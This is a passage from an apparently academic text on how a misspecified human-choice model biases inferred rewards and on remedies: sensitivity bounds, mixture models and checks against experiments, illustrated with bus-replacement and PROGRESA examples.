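In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if the bias is chosen to do the most damage. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Large errors can arise when some choices are rare. If an owner replaces new machines 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, fewer than one decision in a hundred changes, but the estimated replacement cost rises by 4.4 units.

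The bad cases also occur outside worst-case constructions. In O'Briant's grid simulations, mistaking random wind for preference shocks reversed the sign of an estimated reward.

### Mistakes about as large as the standard error

Bugni and Ura study the case where the model's mistake is small enough to be comparable to sampling error. They let the gap between the model and the true choice probabilities shrink like n^(−δ) as the sample size n grows, with δ unknown. The gap could come from a cost formula that is slightly too simple, a small minority of people with different preferences, or people who don't always pick the best option. As with numerical approximation errors, the usual confidence intervals remain valid in large samples only if the gap shrinks faster than 1/√n, that is, if δ is above ½.

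They tested this on a version of the bus problem with 20 mileage levels. The analyst assumes that running costs rise linearly, by 0.05 per level, but the true cost also has a small quadratic term. The table gives results for 1,000 observations, averaged over 20,000 simulated datasets. The coverage figures are calculated assuming normally distributed estimates and accurate standard errors.

| δ | True cost at top mileage (straight line: 1.00) | Bias in the slope | Standard deviation | Approximate coverage of 95% interval |
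|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 95% |
| ½ | 1.32 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 47% |
| ⅓ | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.009 | Almost none |

In the middle row, the formula is wrong by up to about a third of a unit, less than the standard deviation of the shocks (about 1.28). An analyst could easily overlook this error, but it halves coverage.

Bugni and Ura prove that iterating Aguirregabiria and Mira's method doesn't reduce the bias. Mistakes from earlier rounds disappear because small errors in an optimal policy have no first-order effect on future value, but the latest round introduces the same bias again. Bugni and Ura recommend stopping after the first round, which saves computing time without making the estimates worse in large samples.

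Analysts can learn from the theory that their estimates may be biased, but they can't use it to remove the bias because they don't know the size or direction of the model's mistake. The theory also assumes that the mistake shrinks as the sample grows. Bugni and Ura say that this assumption is a mathematical device and should not be taken literally. A person's present bias, for example, does not depend on how many observations the analyst has.

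### Bounds that relax one assumption

Another response is to report the range of answers that remain possible when an assumption is relaxed. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, do this for the distribution of the shocks. They consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. For each, they look for parameters that reproduce the observed choice probabilities and satisfy the Bellman equation. They then report the smallest and largest predictions. To make this feasible, they convert the search over distributions, for each trial value of the parameters, into a convex problem with few unknowns.

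One of their examples is a monopolist who decides each period whether to operate in a market. The entry cost is 9 and the government offers a subsidy of 0.9. With Gumbel shocks, the model predicts that the subsidy raises the probability of entry from 93.6 to 95.0 per cent when demand is high and from 87.5 to 90.3 per cent when it is medium. With other shock distributions, the subsidy might have no effect. When demand is high, this becomes possible once the distribution is as far from the Gumbel as a Gumbel shifted by about a quarter of the subsidy. At larger distances, the probability of entry could also rise to 100 per cent. The rest of the model ensures that the subsidy never reduces entry, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the shape of the shock distribution.

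Their other example supports a firmer conclusion. In a one-period game between two firms, a tax reduces the predicted probability of a monopoly from 75 to 14 per cent if the shocks are normally distributed. Across all mean-zero distributions that fit the data, the probability under the tax ranges from 0 to 38 per cent. The exact prediction is therefore unreliable, but the tax reduces the probability by about half or more under all of these distributions.

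*Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Lau, 2024) varies the discount factor instead. The simplest version of the method calculates how fast each estimate changes with the discount factor by solving a system of linear equations, so the analyst doesn't have to re-estimate the model. Lau also re-estimated the costs for Rust's 1975 buses at several discount factors and predicted the effects of a 10 per cent cut in maintenance costs.

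| β | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost per mileage level | Replacement probability at top mileage after the cut | Average gain in value from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 | 0.012 | 9.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 0.005 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 0.002 | 6.0% | 73.09 |

The gain in value becomes far larger because a patient manager adds up gains over many more months. Multiplying it by 1 − β converts it to a monthly gain, which falls from 0.047 to 0.007. Whether the gain rises or falls therefore depends on whether the analyst expresses welfare as a total value or a monthly amount.

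The range of plausible discount factors is wide. Lau cites a study of consumer goods that estimated discount factors from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. These numbers probably reflect more than patience, since the same shoppers seem unlikely to be much more patient when buying peanut butter than when buying mayonnaise.

Lau's method also works for other parameters that the analyst fixes in advance. An analyst could add a present-bias factor to the machine model and vary it from 1 to 0.7, which would move the estimated replacement cost for the present-biased owner from 2.22 to 2.00. This range would be more informative than a narrow interval around 2.22, but it includes the true cost only because the analyst thought of present bias and allowed for enough of it.

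The third method deals with hidden factors that persist over time. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, starts from a standard model in which next period's hidden value is a fraction of the current one plus noise. Chen then considers all processes within a chosen distance of it. In the main version, these processes must have the same long-run distribution as the standard model, so they can differ only in how the hidden factor changes over time.

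Chen applied the method to new cars in Britain, Germany and France, where the hidden factor is the appeal of the cars on offer. The estimated response of demand to price changed by at most 15 per cent. The estimated benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars changed more, by up to about 25 per cent in Britain and France and 103 per cent in Germany. The largest German change must have been an increase, because even the lowest German estimate was positive, at $309 million. Chen also applied the method to New York taxi drivers, where one measure of how strongly weekday drivers' hours respond to pay changed by up to 77 per cent.

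These methods replace one precise answer with a range of answers, but each relaxes only the assumption that the analyst chooses to question. The models of Christensen and Connault and of Chen still assume that people plan optimally and understand the risks they face. Chen's approach allows the hidden factor to behave in ways that the analyst does not expect, but assumes that the decision-maker does expect them.

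### Letting people differ

Mixture models deal with differences between people by assuming that the population contains a few types, each with its own θ. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which type, but people's histories provide clues. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller developed a widely used version in 2011, based on the expectation–maximisation algorithm:

1. Guess the share of each type and its parameters.
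2. For each person, use their history to calculate the probability that they belong to each type.
3. Re-estimate the parameters of each type, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to it.
4. Update the shares and repeat until the estimates settle.

In the machine example, a model with one type implies that past replacements don't help predict the next one once we know whether the current machine is new or worn. With two types, owners replace a new machine 34 per cent of the time if its predecessor was also replaced while new, but only 27 per cent if its predecessor was worn, because the first group contains a larger share of owners with low replacement costs. An analyst who follows the same owners for long enough can use such patterns to estimate both costs. Single snapshots of different owners don't contain this information, and Steinhardt and Evans warn that most records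 of online behaviour are such snapshots.

If the number of types is fixed and correct, and the histories identify them, the mixture model is an ordinary parametric model and the classical standard errors apply. But the analyst must choose the number of types, and a persistent hidden state could produce much the same patterns as permanent differences between owners. Each type must also follow the softmax model, so a mixture of rational types may still infer the wrong rewards for people who are present-biased or misinformed.

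### Checking a prediction against an experiment

The most direct test is to predict the result of an experiment before using its data. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government had randomly chosen which villages would receive the payments first, so researchers could measure the effect by comparing villages.

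Todd and Wolpin fitted a dynamic model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using no data from families who were already receiving the programme's payments for school attendance. The model could still predict the programme's effect because children's wages differed between families. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a payment for attending school affects the choice much as a lower wage would. The predicted effects on school attendance tracked those measured in the experiment.

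They then used the model to compare other payment schedules, and found one that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment couldn't have shown this directly, because no village had tried that schedule. The experiment still gives some reason to trust the model's answer, since the new schedule also changes payments for attending school.

An accurate prediction of a subsidy's effect gives less reason to trust the estimated preferences, because choices can determine that effect even when they leave the preferences ambiguous. In the machine example, a model that ignores the two types of owner predicts a replacement rate of 44.6 per cent under the subsidy, while the actual rate is 41.8 per cent. An experiment that measured the rate to within a percentage point would therefore show that something was wrong. The same experiment would not detect present bias or wrong beliefs,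 because a model that ignores either one is off by less than half a point.

Other experiments could detect the misinformed and present-biased owners. If someone told the misinformed owners how long new machines last, their replacement rate would fall from 36.5 to 33.9 per cent, while the fitted model predicts no change because it assumes that they already know. Present-biased owners would replace machines more often if they had to choose next month's replacement rule today, because the cost would no longer be immediate. The fitted model again predicts no change.
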